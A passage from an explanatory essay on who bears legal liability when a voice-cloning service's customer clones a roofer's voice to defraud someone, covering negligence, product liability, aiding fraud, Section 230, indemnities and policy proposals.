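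Her larger problem is that she lost only money. Courts in many states limit negligence claims between strangers to physical injury and property damage, because financial losses can spread to an unlimited number of people. That concern has little force here, since the loss was specific and the developer could have prevented it within minutes. A court might therefore make an exception, though she can't count on it.

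### Product liability and aiding a fraud

A product liability claim would concern the service's design rather than the slow response. The second customer could argue that the service was defective because it lacked a live consent check, which would have prevented anyone from cloning a voice from a radio advertisement. The tests by Consumer Reports and Proof News would help her show that the weakness was well known and that safer designs existed.

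A developer facing a product liability claim would argue that it sells a service rather than a product. That defence is weaker than it used to be. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to continue in a case about a teenager's suicide. Claims for purely financial loss are still harder to bring, because product liability mainly covers injury and damage to property other than the product itself.

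The European Union's new Product Liability Directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software, but it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

A claim for aiding a fraud may suit the second customer better, since fraud law exists to compensate people for lost money. In many states she would need to prove that the developer actually knew about the fraud and gave it substantial help. The employee's match on Monday is strong evidence of knowledge, and Wednesday's recording was fairly direct help.

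The developer would probably cite *Twitter v. Taamneh*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2023 that social media companies hadn't aided a terrorist attack merely by running services that terrorists also used. But those companies had no comparable warning about a particular user and crime. The developer's better argument is that its software made the recording automatically and nobody at the company intended to help. A court could accept that if confusion at the company delayed its response by three days, but perhaps not if the delay lasted three months.

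Suppliers who knowingly serve criminals can also face prosecution. *The AI Deception Machine*, Winters's (2026) Senate testimony for the Consumer Federation of America, describes the case of Epsilon Data Management, which sold lists of vulnerable older Americans to scammers and agreed with the Justice Department in 2021 to pay victims $127.5 million. Neglecting one report is far less serious, but a developer that kept a known fraud ring as a customer because the ring bought the most expensive plan would be much closer to what Epsilon did.

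### Does Section 230 protect a cloned voice?

Section 230 is a 1996 US law under which an online service isn't treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It protects a social network from most lawsuits over its users' posts. It doesn't cover content that the service helped to create.

The fraudster supplied a sample of the roofer's voice and the words to be spoken, and the developer's model produced the speech. The developer can argue that its software is a neutral tool, like a word processor. The second customer can answer that she believed the message only because it sounded like the roofer, and that the developer's model created that resemblance.

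Her argument seems stronger. In a 2008 case about the housing site Roommates.com, a federal appeals court held that a service loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The law's two main authors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have also said that it wasn't meant to cover generative AI. Still, the question appears unsettled, and Lee and colleagues stress that the answer depends on the defendant's role and the legal theory.

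The developer could also argue that whether to close an account is a publisher's decision, regardless of who made the recording. Courts have often accepted this argument when plaintiffs complained that a website failed to remove a user or a post. But giving an audio file to one customer, who then leaves it on someone's voicemail, does not much resemble publishing.

Section 230 may not protect a developer that breaks a promise to a victim. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her, and she said a Yahoo executive had promised to have them removed. The appeals court rejected her negligence claim but allowed one based on the promise. If the developer had told the roofer on Monday that it would close the account that day, and he had not warned his customers because of that, he might have a similar claim. Companies should still tell victims what they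 will do, because victims need to know whether to take other precautions. But they should say that an account is closed only after someone has closed it.

Section 230 might not block the roofer's ELVIS Act claim, because it has an exception for intellectual property claims. Appeals courts disagree about whether this exception includes state laws protecting a person's voice and likeness.

### What a contract can shift

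A developer's terms can include an indemnity, which requires the customer to cover the developer's costs if the customer's recordings lead to a lawsuit. An indemnity is useful against an advertising agency that forgot to get an actor's consent, but not against a fraudster who paid with a stolen card.

The indemnity is worth more if there is a reseller between them, provided the contract doesn't cap it too low. Suppose the developer pays the second customer $20,000 and its own lawyers $60,000, and the reseller's liability is capped at 12 months of fees, or $6,000. The developer would still bear $74,000. Lee and colleagues advise companies to review their suppliers' indemnities, liability caps and notice requirements, as well as their own insurance, because their policies can leave a loss caused by a deepfake uncovered.

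The developer's terms don't bind people who never accepted them. A liability cap or an arbitration clause can limit what a customer claims from the developer, but not what the roofer or the second customer claims, and it can't stop a regulator from acting. Many states also refuse to enforce terms that excuse a company from its own gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. Even an indemnity from an honest reseller may not cover Thursday's loss, because courts often require clear wording before they make one company pay for another's carelessness. If the developer ignored the report for three days, the reseller will argue that the delay was careless.

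### Who should bear the loss?

Winters argues that the law should place responsibility on the companies best able to prevent harm. He wants Congress to require consent checks before companies let users clone real people's voices, and to reject new legal immunities for AI developers. His organisation calls the Rytr reversal a "corporate pardon". Truth in Advertising, another consumer group, asked for a narrower rule. According to its page *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*, it urged the FTC to ban supplying the means of impersonation when the supplier knows people use them to deceive.

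Consumer groups often add that technology companies profit from fraud. This argument is persuasive for a platform that sells scammers millions of dollars of advertising, but less so for a service that earns $6 a month from a fraudster who steals $20,000. The small fee does support another of their arguments, that prevention is cheap, because the developer loses almost no revenue by closing the account.

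As developers and their investors argue, the person who commits the fraud should pay for it. But that person is often abroad, unidentified or broke, so the loss usually has to fall on the developer, a bank or the victim. Developers and investors have a stronger objection to a general duty on all developers, which is that a two-person start-up would find it much harder than ElevenLabs to monitor every customer.

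Civil-liberties groups worry about lawful speech too, as EFF did over the NO FAKES Act. Lee and colleagues describe *Kohls v. Bonta*, in which a federal court struck down a California law on election deepfakes for restricting protected speech. A similar law requiring voice companies to block misleading political recordings could well be struck down too. But the First Amendment doesn't protect the roofer's impersonator, and a duty to act on credible reports of theft would rarely affect a satirist.

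A duty limited to credible reports would also address most of the concern about small and open projects. It would not require the impossible of a researcher who has released a model and has no account to close. A small online service might reasonably take a day where a large one takes an hour, but neither should need several days to pause one account after finding a match.

"Reason to know" is the hardest part to define. In the earlier example of a service's filter, only about one alert in 112 was a fraud. If every alert gave the developer reason to know, a company could reduce its liability by switching the filter off. Requiring actual knowledge would let a company reduce its liability by leaving complaints unread. Under a workable law, the developer's time to act would begin when a credible report arrives or a reviewer confirms an alert, and a report would count as received even if nobody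 at the company had opened it.
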